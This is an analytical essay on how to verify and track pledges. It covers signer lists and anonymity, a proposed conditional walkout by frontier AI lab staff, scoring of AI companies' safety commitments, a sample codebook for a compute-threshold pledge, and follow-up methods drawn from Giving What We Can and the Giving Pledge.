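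Readers have to take more on trust with other employee letters. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (Paoli, 2025) reports on a letter whose signers were all unnamed. The figure of "hundreds" of signers in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) comes from the organisers.

Deleting a signer's identity protects her well, because nobody can steal the record or force the organisers to hand it over. But it also means that a tracker could not ask her in 2028 what she had done, or look for her patents. She could not withdraw her signature either, because nobody could tell which "Anonymous, Google" was hers. This matters little for "We Will Not Be Divided", because its signers promised nothing about their own work. If it had been a pledge, a tracker would have had to mark about half the list "unknown" permanently.

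A partial remedy is for the organiser to give each anonymous signer a random code before deleting her details. She could later use the code to re-affirm the pledge, withdraw from it or report whether she has kept it, without giving her name again. But nobody could compare her answers with public records, and signers who lost their codes could no longer respond.

### Removing duplicates

People often sign twice by accident, for instance because their name didn't appear the first time. Comparing names misses some duplicates, since one person may sign as both Dan and Daniel, and it can wrongly match two people who share a name. Comparing e-mail addresses works better, but the registry then has to keep them.

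The mathematicians keep a fingerprint of each address instead of the address itself. The software puts the address into a standard form and combines it with a secret key to calculate a code, the fingerprint. The same address always produces the same code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the address. According to the Leiden Declaration's *Privacy notice* (2026), the registry removes the full address seven days after moderators approve or reject the signature, but keeps the fingerprint. It can then recognise a returning signer, but it has no address for sending her questions.

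Anyone who had both the database and the key could still identify signers by running a company's staff directory through the same calculation and seeing which fingerprints matched. Fingerprints also miss duplicates when a person signs with two addresses, or once through ORCID and once by e-mail. A signer who changes jobs usually gets a new address, and so looks like a new person.

Merging lists can count people twice. When the Future of Life Institute added Ekō's signatures to the superintelligence statement, it couldn't know how many people had signed both unless it could compare e-mail addresses. At worst, double counting would inflate the total of 71,390 by about 7%, which hardly matters for a petition. A tracker would do better to leave imported names out, because it may be unable to contact those people.

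### Publishing the list

An organiser can avoid most public embarrassment by having somebody read each name before it appears. The organisers of an earlier petition defending the blogger Scott Alexander's anonymity checked names by hand every hour or two. The mathematicians' software approves low-risk signatures automatically and sends the rest to moderators, who aim to review them within a day. Either approach is less trouble than having to explain a fake signature, such as one in the name of the president of China.

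*Pacing the Frontier* lists an employer beside each name, often with a job title, and 76 signers had added comments when it had 1,171 signatures. Job titles help a tracker because they record each signer's role at the time. The date of each signature and the version of the text they signed would help even more and reveal very little extra about the signer.

Organisations are also best kept off a list of individuals. The Leiden Declaration's *About this website* page says that institutional endorsements appear separately and don't count as signatures. A professor who signs with her university's name beside her own hasn't promised anything on the university's behalf.

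### Corrections and withdrawals

Most corrections are small. If a moderator finds something unclear in an e-mail signature before publication, the mathematicians' registry can send the signer a link, valid for seven days, to revise her name, affiliation or comment. A change of employer needs more care, because overwriting the old employer would erase the record of where the signer worked when she made the promise. Adding the new employer on a dated line underneath would keep both.

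Someone who has been impersonated can't withdraw the signature in the normal way, because the confirmation link would go to the impersonator. The Leiden Declaration reviewers instead try to identify the complainant independently, for example through a verified university address. If the case is still ambiguous, they write to the address used for signing and allow seven days for a reply. They remove the signature if nobody answers or the dispute stays unresolved.

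Removing a signature that has been reported as fake, if the signer doesn't answer a follow-up e-mail, is sensible for a petition, where a false name does more harm than a missing one. But a signer who had broken a pledge could use the same rule to get her name removed, by reporting her own signature as fake and ignoring the e-mail. A pledge registry should instead mark the signature as disputed, with the date, and remove it from public view but keep the private record.

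Genuine withdrawals raise a similar difficulty. Mathematicians can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, after proving their identity the same way they did when signing. The registry then marks the entry as withdrawn, blanks its public fields, and deletes the ORCID number or e-mail fingerprint. The organisers can still see that a signature ended, but they no longer have the identifier that linked it to a person. They also warn signers that they can't remove copies held by outsiders.

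Erasing this much would be a mistake for a pledge, because a signer who broke her promise could then withdraw and leave no trace of having made it. Publishing a list of people who withdrew would disclose too much, embarrassing those who were honest about leaving while those who silently stopped caring stayed listed as signers.

The best compromise is probably for the organiser to keep a private record of each person's name, the version they signed, and the dates they signed and withdrew, and to publish only the number of withdrawals. The organiser would have to tell people this before they sign.

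### A pledge with sealed names

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May 2026 proposal for a conditional walkout, was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to halt their work on mirror life, a potentially catastrophic technology. Organisers would first survey employees at seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) to find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable, then build a secure website to collect signatures.

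Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret at first. They would publish anonymised tallies, such as "Org. A: 27", so that the public could see how many people were willing to walk out and signers could tell when they might soon have to. Once every lab reached the threshold, the organisers would publish the names and the walkout would begin.

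Suppose there are three companies and the threshold is 100 signers at each. Ruth signs as an employee of Company C and then takes a job at Company B.

| Event | Company A | Company B | Company C | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ruth moves | 140 | 99 | 101 | No |
| Ruth leaves C and revokes her pledge | 140 | 99 | 100 | No |
| Ruth signs again at B | 140 | 100 | 100 | Yes |

The pledge starts with 340 signers, well over 300, but hasn't taken effect because Company B is one signer short. Ruth's move leaves the total at 340 but commits all of them to walking out.

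Now suppose that Company C had only 100 signers, and that Ruth signs at Company B but forgets to revoke her pledge at C. The registry shows 100 signers at both companies, so the organisers publish everybody's names. But Company C really has only 99, so the condition wasn't met, and nobody can make the names secret again. Comparing work addresses wouldn't have caught the mistake, because Ruth's two addresses are different. The registry has to compare the real names it holds, and should check that everybody still works where they say before it releases any names.

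Employers could also exploit the system. A manager could learn the company's letter by asking a loyal employee to sign and watching which tally rose. If Company B were at 90, its managers could get ten people to sign insincerely and expose the other 330 signers. Updating the tallies only once a week would help hide which company a new signer belongs to. A final private round, in which each signer confirms before any names are published, would help protect honest signers from being exposed by insincere ones, although some sincere people would probably back out too.

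The condition also means that too few signatures at any one lab would prevent the walkout. According to the proposal, researchers at Chinese labs may face greater government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. If hardly anyone at DeepSeek dared to sign, the walkout would never start, however many people signed in California.

### Proving employment without giving a name

The organisers of such a pledge would hold a list of signatories that several powerful companies would want to see. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof offers a partial way to check signatories' employment without alerting their employers. It lets a person show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *EL PASSO* (2020), a design for private sign-in, gives the example of someone whose age a trusted body has certified as 20. She can then prove to a website that she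 is over 18 without revealing her exact age. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes the same approach for proving that a person belongs to a group.

Someone still has to certify that a signer works at the company. *ZKlaims* (Schanzenbach, Kilian and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that relies on credentials from trusted third parties, and an AI company is unlikely to issue credentials for a walkout against itself. But many companies already issue login tokens that could serve the same purpose. When an employee uses her work account to log in to another website, the sign-in system produces a token, a short, digitally signed message that confirms who she is. *zkLogin* (2024) describes a working system, built for blockchain accounts, that lets users prove they hold a genuine token without revealing its sensitive details.

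A pledge registry could adapt this. Ruth would log in with her work account, and her own computer would receive the token. The computer would produce a proof that the token was genuine and that the address in it ended in her company's domain. She would send the registry only the proof, so it could add one to the company's tally without learning her name.

Logging in could expose Ruth, because the sign-in provider can normally see which website she is logging in to. *ExPrESSO* (2025) describes a workaround that lets the website prove it is an approved member of the system without revealing which member it is. But the provider has to install it, and here the provider works for Ruth's employer.

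Preventing duplicate signatures is also difficult. To stop Ruth from signing twice, the registry needs a code that is the same each time she signs. If the software calculates the code from her account details alone, her employer can calculate it for every employee and look for matches. If the code also depends on a secret she chooses, she can choose another secret and sign again. A third party could hold one secret for each person, but then signers would have to trust it.

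The proof is also only as reliable as the company's accounts. An employer that controls its own sign-in system could create fake employee accounts to push a tally over the threshold. Even a genuine account shows only that Ruth works at the company, not that she trains models there.

Finally, a proof that hides Ruth's name can't reveal it when the threshold is met, so she would also have to send her name in encrypted form, with a further proof that it matched the name in her token. The organisers could split the decryption key among, say, five trustees, any three of whom could unlock the list together. Signers would then have to trust that no three trustees would open the list early, and that at least three would still have their part of the key when the threshold was met.

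## Turning a promise into items that can be scored

Besides a list of verified signers, a tracker needs a codebook, a set of written rules for what evidence shows that someone kept or broke the pledge. People who track AI companies have already written some. Much of their method would work for individuals, but parts of it would be unfair to them.

### Eight commitments, thirty questions

In 2023, the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments about safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Nobody in government had the job of checking what the companies did next, but Wang, Huang and colleagues did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

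The researchers first split the commitments into yes-or-no questions. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. This became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. The eight commitments produced 30 questions. The researchers took each question from the commitments' own wording, so they graded companies only on what the companies had promised.

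Some of that wording was too vague to score. For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers decided that a company passed if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection met that standard.

The researchers used as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, news stories and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team settled the pair's disagreements. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 53%.

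The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when about half the answers are "yes", two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. A common correction divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which here gives roughly (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.5. So the scorers, working from company documents, got about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments and uneven documentation, and a pledge by an individual could easily have both problems.

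They also published every score with its justification, so readers can find mistakes. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with 0% for protecting model weights, and the abstract gives an average of 17%, but the charts show Palantir at 100% and the average at 23%. Palantir's three points account for the whole difference between the two averages and raise its overall score from 37% to 47%. A tracker of individuals would probably have to keep most of its evidence private, so a similar mistake about a person could go unnoticed for years.

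### What Apple's 13% means

A zero in this study meant that the researchers had not found enough published evidence. For 14 of Apple's 26 zeros, the only justification is that they found no relevant evidence. In other cases they found some, but not enough. For example, Apple had described attacking its own models to find faults, but lost the point because it didn't specify in its report which kinds of risk the attacks covered.

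The companies hadn't promised to publish such evidence, except under the one commitment about public reporting. Apple may therefore have kept many commitments without showing it. If the 14 blanks count as unknown, Apple kept between 4 and 18 of the 30 items (13% to 60%), and the upper limit is actually higher because some of the other zeros are also unknowns. Apple had also signed only five months earlier, compared with seventeen months for the first companies.

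Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that companies control their own scores, since they decide what to publish and could usually publish a little more with no downside. This seems fair to a company of Apple's size, which surely has the staff to write a paragraph about who has access to its weights. But the rule makes the score a measure of disclosure as well as conduct. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and their scores may reflect better conduct or just more disclosure.

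The study also scored some companies too generously, giving full marks for watermarking audio and images to those that made neither. Cohere got 4 of its 13 points this way, and without those four questions its score would fall from 43% to 35%. A better scoring system would have a third answer, "does not apply", and leave those questions out of the total.

### Who keeps the scores up to date

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that by February 2025 they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their models. When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a small American watchdog, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which gave each company a letter grade. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Six companies got an F, and ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

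A letter grade combines whether a company published a policy with how good the policy is, and people argue much more about the second. Other groups separate the two. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, without grading them. Comparing that list with the original signers shows that six had not published one: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess the quality of twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. They found many commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

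The governments that received the promise did less to track it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a web page that records who signed. Officials last updated it three days before the deadline, to add new signatories. Outsiders had to track whether the signatories kept their commitments.

They did so on very little money. In late 2024, The Midas Project's only full-time employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. The organization had got through its first months on less than $25,000 and volunteer help, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Johnston wrote that some institutions found the work hard to support because it was so adversarial, which brought legal and reputational risks. The organization refuses donations from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, which protects its independence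 but excludes some of the richest people in the field.

The legal risk was real, as OpenAI later subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including Johnston's group, which he discusses on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. A lone volunteer would have even less protection, and should probably talk to a lawyer before publishing verdicts on named engineers.

The Midas Project doesn't seem to have kept its Seoul tracker up to date. In March 2026, its home page still introduced the tracker with the words "The deadline has now arrived", more than a year after the deadline. The group had moved on to a dashboard called Watchtower, which records when companies change or violate their safety policies. That is arguably a better use of a small staff, but it means the Seoul grades only show how companies were doing in February 2025.

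AI Lab Watch was smaller still. Zach Stein-Perlman started it in 2024, alone and without funding. He scored frontier labs on whether they did what he thought they should do for safety. A separate page collected the labs' promises, but according to AI Lab Watch it was "not connected to the scorecard". He rebuilt the scorecard in 2025, and admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. It is unclear whether anybody still maintains it in late 2026. One-person projects often end when that person moves on, so they may not last long enough to track a pledge that runs until 2030.

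The best-maintained scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which is backed by a funded organisation and a panel of experts. The institute also surveys companies, with 16 questions about whistleblowing alone, so they can report things they haven't published. Because the institute repeats the index, readers can follow changes. Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

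### Eggs

Before he turned to AI, Johnston worked at The Humane League, an animal charity that founded one of the most mature trackers of company promises. The charity's Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, checks every year whether food companies have stopped buying eggs from caged hens. Sarfas reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The count covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

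This looks much better than the AI companies' record, but the promise is also much easier to check. It has a deadline, it concerns something a company buys, and it means nearly the same thing for a hotel chain as for a mayonnaise maker. The alliance also scores reporting separately from fulfilment. Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* describes how the alliance ranks companies on how well they report their progress. A company can therefore rank poorly for failing to report without being accused of breaking its promise, a distinction missing from Apple's 13%.

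Even a pledge to use only cage-free eggs needs a codebook to define what counts as keeping it. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, for reaching 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, however, only 62% of its eggs were physically cage-free. It covered the rest with credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere. Lagardère was open about this, and the credits may do hens just as much good, but someone had to decide that they counted toward the 100%.

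A high rate also doesn't show that the promises changed anything. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that ten US states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies would have had to switch anyway. The rate counts every company equally, even though one large company that misses its deadline could affect more hens than fifty small ones that meet theirs.

### What fails to carry over to a person

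A tracker of individuals can copy much of this. It can split the promise into questions, keep close to the original wording, set a cut-off date, have two people score separately and record the evidence for each answer. The number of judgments can also be manageable, since asking one question about each of 480 signers takes no more judgments than asking 30 questions about each of 16 companies. But a scorer can answer a dozen questions from one company report, whereas each signer has to be looked up separately.

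The larger difficulty is that individual researchers may disclose less than companies do. Companies publish policies and technical reports, and they have press offices. When a journalist from MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments what they had done, six replied. An engineer may publish nothing for years. She has no duty to tell anybody what she is working on, and she may have signed an agreement not to. The argument that companies control their own scores therefore doesn't apply to her, and scoring her silence as a zero would punish her for her employer's secrecy.

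Companies also mostly promise to do things, while individuals often promise not to. A document can show that a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, but not that an engineer never worked on a certain kind of model. The White House study gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other actions undermined the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A pledge not to do something can't be scored this way, because an engineer who pledged not to work on weapons breaks that pledge by accepting one project, even if she turned down nine others.

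Percentages are of little use for individuals. A company that keeps 25 out of 30 promises has done fairly well, but most personal pledges contain one or two promises. The tracker has to give a verdict on each promise, and it will sometimes be wrong about a named person.

### A codebook for one pledge

Disputes over company promises show what a codebook has to settle in advance. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused it of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

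Putting a number in the promise doesn't prevent this. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model scored 49%. Anthropic instead changed its promise in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. An individual could sincerely do any of these things, for instance by deciding that their work doesn't count as "support" under the autonomous weapons pledge.

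Suppose some researchers want to sign this invented pledge: "I will not work on training systems above threshold T before date D." They set T at 10^27 arithmetic operations, roughly fifty times the usual outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, and D at 1 January 2030. A short codebook could look like this.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A model is above T if its developer used, or plans to use, more than 10^27 operations to train it, adding all stages of training together. |
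| Act | The signer writes or runs code for the training, makes or chooses its data, adapts a method for it, or decides its goals, staff or schedule. |
| Scope | The rule covers paid and unpaid work, by employees, contractors and advisers. It applies only if the signer knows that the model is above T. |
| Period | The pledge runs from the day of signing until D. Work in that period counts even if the training finishes later. |
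| Exceptions | Signers may test or monitor a model without changing it, and may publish research that anyone can use. A signer who learns that a model is above T has 30 days to hand over her work. |
| Evidence of a breach | The tracker needs a public statement by the signer, or a document from the developer describing her part in the training. It also needs good evidence that the model is above T and that she knew. An employer's name or a job title is not enough. |
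| Evidence of keeping | The signer gives an account of her work that covers the whole period being checked, and nothing in the public record contradicts it. |
| Unknown | The tracker uses this for everything else, including silence and models that could be on either side of T. It records the reason. |

The standard of evidence for recording a breach is deliberately high, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed breach. "Unknown" entries are more useful when they are separated by reason, such as developers keeping the size of their training runs secret, as they often do, or people not replying. If most are due to secrecy about models, the signers can do little about it, but if most are due to people not replying, the organisers could write to them again.

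A retired professor and an engineer who turned down a job at a frontier lab would both count as keeping the pledge. A tracker could note, as with the Never Again pledge, which promises never required the signer to do anything.

The threshold will become less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing. By 2029, a model below T might be far more capable than anything the signers had in mind, and somebody who trained it would still be keeping the pledge to the letter. The organisers could have used a measure of capability instead, but they would have had to choose a test, and xAI's example isn't encouraging.

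### Three hard cases

Wang and colleagues refined their rules whenever the two scorers disagreed during scoring. Organisers of a personal pledge need a settled text before anyone signs, so they should first have two people try the codebook on invented cases, then publish the corrected version beside the pledge. They could reasonably start with the cases below.

Helen manages 80 people at a frontier lab, and one of her teams is training a model that she knows is above T. She hasn't written code in years, but she moved six engineers onto the project and approved its start date. She has broken the pledge, because she decided the staff and the schedule. The company's finance director, who only paid for the computers, would not have broken it. The rule doesn't cover everyone the training depends on, because it would then have to include people as far removed from the work as the caterers. Some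 people will still think it treats the finance director too leniently, since the training couldn't have happened without the money.

A tracker's entry for Helen would depend on what outsiders know about her role. If they know only that she is a "vice president, research", her entry is "unknown". If the developer's technical report names her as the person in charge of training and gives the model's size, her entry is "broken". Trackers using the codebook will therefore record more broken pledges at companies that credit their staff openly, although the conduct of those staff may be no worse. This is another reason to be careful about comparing companies by their employees' results.

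Martin, a safety researcher, has invented a way to train models to admit when they don't know something. This makes models more honest, but also more useful and easier to sell. The codebook allows open research, so he can publish the method without breaking the pledge, even if another lab then uses it on an enormous model. But he would break the pledge by spending a month adapting the method for his own lab's model above T, even though he would be trying to make the model safer.

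Many safety researchers would find this absurd, with some reason. They may have understood the pledge as a promise not to make AI more powerful, and the model would be built without Martin anyway, but would be less honest. The organisers could add an exception for safety work, but a lot of work makes a model both safer and more capable, so many of the project's engineers could claim the exception in good faith. It seems better to keep the rule and make it obvious before anyone signs, so that people like Martin can decline. Signatories could still do a good deal of safety work on large models under the existing exception for testing and monitoring, which is easier to apply because it depends on whether they changed the model, not why.

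Dina is a chemist who works from home for a data company. She writes difficult questions and marks an AI model's answers. Her employer sells her work to a client it won't name, and the client uses it to train a model above T. She is producing training data for that model, but she hasn't broken the pledge because she doesn't know what the model is. The tracker will probably enter her as "unknown", since technical reports rarely name the people who marked the answers, and she can't give a full account of work whose purpose she doesn't know.

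The codebook is a little too lenient here, because it rewards contractors for not asking whether a model is above T. The organisers could require a signer who has good reason to suspect that it is to ask, and to stop work if nobody will tell her. That would close the gap, but it would burden Dina much more than Helen, who can find out the size of a training run by asking a colleague down the corridor. If the organisers want contractors to sign, they might reasonably leave the gap open and say so in the codebook.

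## Asking signers to report and re-affirm

Under the codebook above, a tracker can't record a pledge as kept until the signer has given an account of her own work, so someone has to ask her for one. Giving What We Can has asked its members a similar question for more than a decade, and most of them eventually stop answering. If most signers of a safety pledge stop answering too, how much a tracker can learn depends on how persistently it follows up with a few of them and on what the pledge said about not responding.

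### What Giving What We Can records

Giving What We Can members record their donations on a web page called the Pledge Dashboard. According to *How do I view my pledge progress or report donations*, a member enters her income for a period, usually a year, and can then see whether her donations add up to the percentage she pledged. Donations made through Giving What We Can's website are added automatically, but she has to enter the rest herself. Recording is optional, so a member can keep her pledge without ever opening the dashboard.

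Many members never open it, or stop after a while. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of people who take the 10% pledge record a donation in their first year, but only about 30% do so five years later. The decline follows a simple curve:

share recording after t years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

The part of the membership above the 27.8% floor shrinks by about half each year. The curve gives 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. The floor is based on about ten years of data, so it may not hold for a promise meant to last until retirement. Anyone who records a single donation counts, so the 30% can include members who gave less than a tenth of their income.

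These figures overturned an earlier, more optimistic finding. The organisation's evaluation for 2020 to 2022 found that some members had stopped recording donations, but those who remained recorded more each year, so the average per member held steady or rose. With more data, Whitfield found that recent members who keep recording give about the same amount every year, roughly $8,500, which doesn't make up for the members who stop. The estimate of what an average member records over a lifetime fell from about $136,000 to $88,000.

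### Have the silent members stopped giving?

Some members keep giving without recording it. Several have said so online, including one who had recorded almost nothing in ten years of keeping the pledge. If most members who stop recording are like that, the curve is falling mainly because people tire of filling in the web form, not because they stop giving.

Giving What We Can asked a sample of members whether its records of their 2023 donations were right. Of the 475 who had no donations on record, 48 answered, and 28 of those said they had given. The gap between recorded and actual giving averaged about $4,500 per person. If all 5,300 members with empty records were like the ones who answered, the organisation's records were missing almost $25 million in donations for that year, about as much as the other members in the study had recorded.

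The research team found this hard to believe, and the response rates supported their doubts. About 70% of members with more than $25,000 in recorded donations had answered, compared with 10% of those with none. Members who had donated more seemed more willing to report it. So the team wrote again to 50 members who had recorded nothing and ignored the survey, and looked up 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six replied with a figure, which was zero in every case. Two more said they had donated but didn't say how much.

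Whitfield concludes that perhaps 5% of members with empty records gave in 2023, and that only about 40% of all 10% pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year. (The evaluation's next sentence mistakenly reports 40% as the share who did not give.) These estimates are plausible, but they rely on six people being typical of several thousand. If the two who gave no figure count as donors, the difference between the people who answered the survey and those who answered only when followed up could well be due to chance.

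The question also covered fewer donations than the pledge allows. Members can give to any charity they sincerely believe is among the most effective, so someone could keep the pledge through donations that Giving What We Can wouldn't count, and truthfully answer "zero". Most people who replied to the follow-up said they intended to give later or had lacked income, and members with no income owed nothing under the pledge. The surveys make it likely that many silent members had stopped giving, at least for the year, but they can't show how many had broken the pledge.

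An outside check had already found a large shortfall. The EA Survey is a questionnaire for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many Giving What We Can members come from this movement, and Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, compared the incomes and donations they reported in the survey. Among members who were not students and earned more than $10,000, 52% reported giving at least 10% of their income in 2017. Giving What We Can had earlier estimated that only about 6% of members stopped reporting each year.

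Part of the shortfall comes from measuring donations by calendar year. Some people give two years' donations at once for tax reasons, and when Wildeford averaged 2015 and 2016, the share on track rose to 69%. A commenter called AGB added that the British and Australian tax years don't start in January, so a member who gives exactly 10% every tax year might give 13% in one calendar year and 8% in the next. AGB's best guess was that 73% of surveyed members were keeping the pledge, with a 90% range of 45% to 88%. An AI pledge that left its time period vague would have the same problem.

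Wildeford also looked for 59 apparent pledge-breakers on Giving What We Can's membership roster and could identify only 48. Some of the other 11 may never have taken the pledge.

The survey probably missed the members who mattered most, those who had taken the pledge and then drifted out of the movement. Jeff Kaufman pointed out in the comments that most of them would not fill in a questionnaire about it, and he expected the true rate to be much lower. He suggested picking 25 members at random and pursuing each one with a handwritten letter, a phone call or a message from a friend. Giving What We Can's follow-up six years later had a similar aim, but it used e-mail, which is much easier to ignore than a message from a friend.

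### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose 1,000 researchers have signed an AI pledge. After a year the tracker writes to all of them, and 300 reply. Of these, 270 say they kept the pledge and 30 say they broke it.

The 90% figure covers only the 300 signers who replied. Based on the replies alone, the share of all 1,000 signers who kept their word could be anywhere from 27% (270 signers), if the other 700 all broke the pledge, to 97% (970 signers), if they all kept it.

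Now suppose the tracker picks 100 of the silent signers at random and tries much harder to reach them. Sixty answer, of whom 42 kept the pledge and 18 broke it. The other 40 stay silent, so between 42 and 82 of the 100 kept it. Because the 100 were chosen at random, the tracker can apply the same proportions to all 700 silent signers and estimate that between 294 and 574 of them kept the pledge.

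| | Fewest who could have kept it | Most who could have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 who reported | 270 | 270 |
| The 700 who didn't, before any follow-up | 0 | 700 |
| True rate before the follow-up | 27% | 97% |
| The 700 who didn't, judging by the follow-up | 294 | 574 |
| True rate after the follow-up | 56% | 84% |

This ignores sampling error, which would widen the range by five or six points at each end. Even so, following up with a hundred people has narrowed the range from 70 points to about 40.

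The width of the range is the share of signers who were silent at first times the share of the follow-up sample who stayed silent, or 70% × 40% = 28 points. This is a strong argument for following up persistently with a small sample. If the tracker got replies from 90 of the 100 people in the sample, the range would shrink to 7 points. If it instead used that effort to e-mail all 700 again and got 200 more replies, 500 people would still be silent and the range would be 50 points wide.

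Organisers who want a single number could assume that the last 40 signers, who stayed silent, kept the pledge at the same 70% rate as the 60 who answered. The overall rate would then be 76%. At Giving What We Can, however, the harder members were to reach, the less they seemed to be giving, which is a reason to distrust that assumption.

Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* estimated that between 45% and 80% of the 386 members it covered had kept the pledge that year, but the upper figure depends on an assumption. The minimum counts only the 173 members who had confirmed that they kept the pledge. The maximum is the rate among the 200 members who had recorded both income and donations, applied to everyone on the grounds that the other members were unlikely to have done better. This is probably right. Without that assumption, however, the maximum is 347 out of 386, or 90%, because only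 39 members had supplied full data without showing that they kept the pledge.

The same calculation gives a wide range for the later follow-up. Of the 50 members the team followed up with, two said they had given and six said they hadn't, which leaves 42 unknown. Between 4% and 88% of the 50 could therefore have given something in 2023. The low estimate depends almost entirely on the argument that donors would have been eager to reply. That argument is good, but a tracker that intends to publish a rate should publish the range beside it.

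Some AI signers will reply without being able to discuss their work. An engineer might write back that she still stands by the pledge but can't talk about her project. Although she replied, the organisers should count her with the 700. All these ranges also depend on people answering truthfully. If some of the 270 were lying, the true rate could be below 27%.

### An audit that asked nobody

The administrators of the Giving Pledge, by contrast, say that tracking who has given what is not their job. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded the pledge in 2010. Its signers are billionaires who promise to give away at least half their wealth while they are alive or when they die.

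Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tracked signers' giving from outside. They work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes as a progressive think tank, and they want higher taxes on great fortunes. They took each signer's net worth from Forbes and added up donations from foundations' tax returns, lists of large gifts and news reports. They then divided each signer's total giving by the sum of that giving and their remaining wealth. John and Laura Arnold, for example, had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62%.

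By this measure, of the 32 American signers from 2010 who were still alive and still billionaires, only the Arnolds had reached half. (A couple counts as one signer.) Counting only signers who were still billionaires makes the result look worse. It leaves out another seven original signers who had dropped below a billion dollars largely because they had given so much away, and who were therefore among the most likely to have kept the pledge.

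The other 31 hadn't broken the pledge either, because it lets them wait until they die. Buffett, one of the 31, had given about $55 billion and was worth $162 billion, so by the formula he had given about 25%. On 2 December 2026, IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026) reported that he had died aged 96 and that his children would distribute his remaining shares, worth about $156.6 billion, to four charitable foundations. If they do, he will have more than kept his promise, which an audit sixteen months earlier could not have shown.

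Signers who have died are therefore a fairer test. Collins and colleagues found that 8 of 22 had given away at least half their wealth. Their figures appear inconsistent, however. They count 13 who fell short, which leaves one person unaccounted for, and they put the combined fortunes of 14 of the dead at $59 billion but those of all 22 at $43.4 billion. Some estates were also still unsettled. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with about $20 billion, and it may be years before anyone knows how much of it goes to charity.

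"Half" is also ambiguous in the Giving Pledge. Albert Ueltschi had put about half his assets in trust for his heirs before he died, which left a smaller fortune to measure his giving against. The pledge has no codebook, and one would need a rule for whether to count assets like these.

The researchers counted gifts to the signers' own foundations, which make up $164 billion of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers had given. The audit has gaps where money moves through private companies and donor-advised funds (accounts where donors can hold money before passing it on to charities), because neither has to reveal who gave what. A billionaire who gives generously but privately will therefore look stingy, just as a secretive AI company can look careless.

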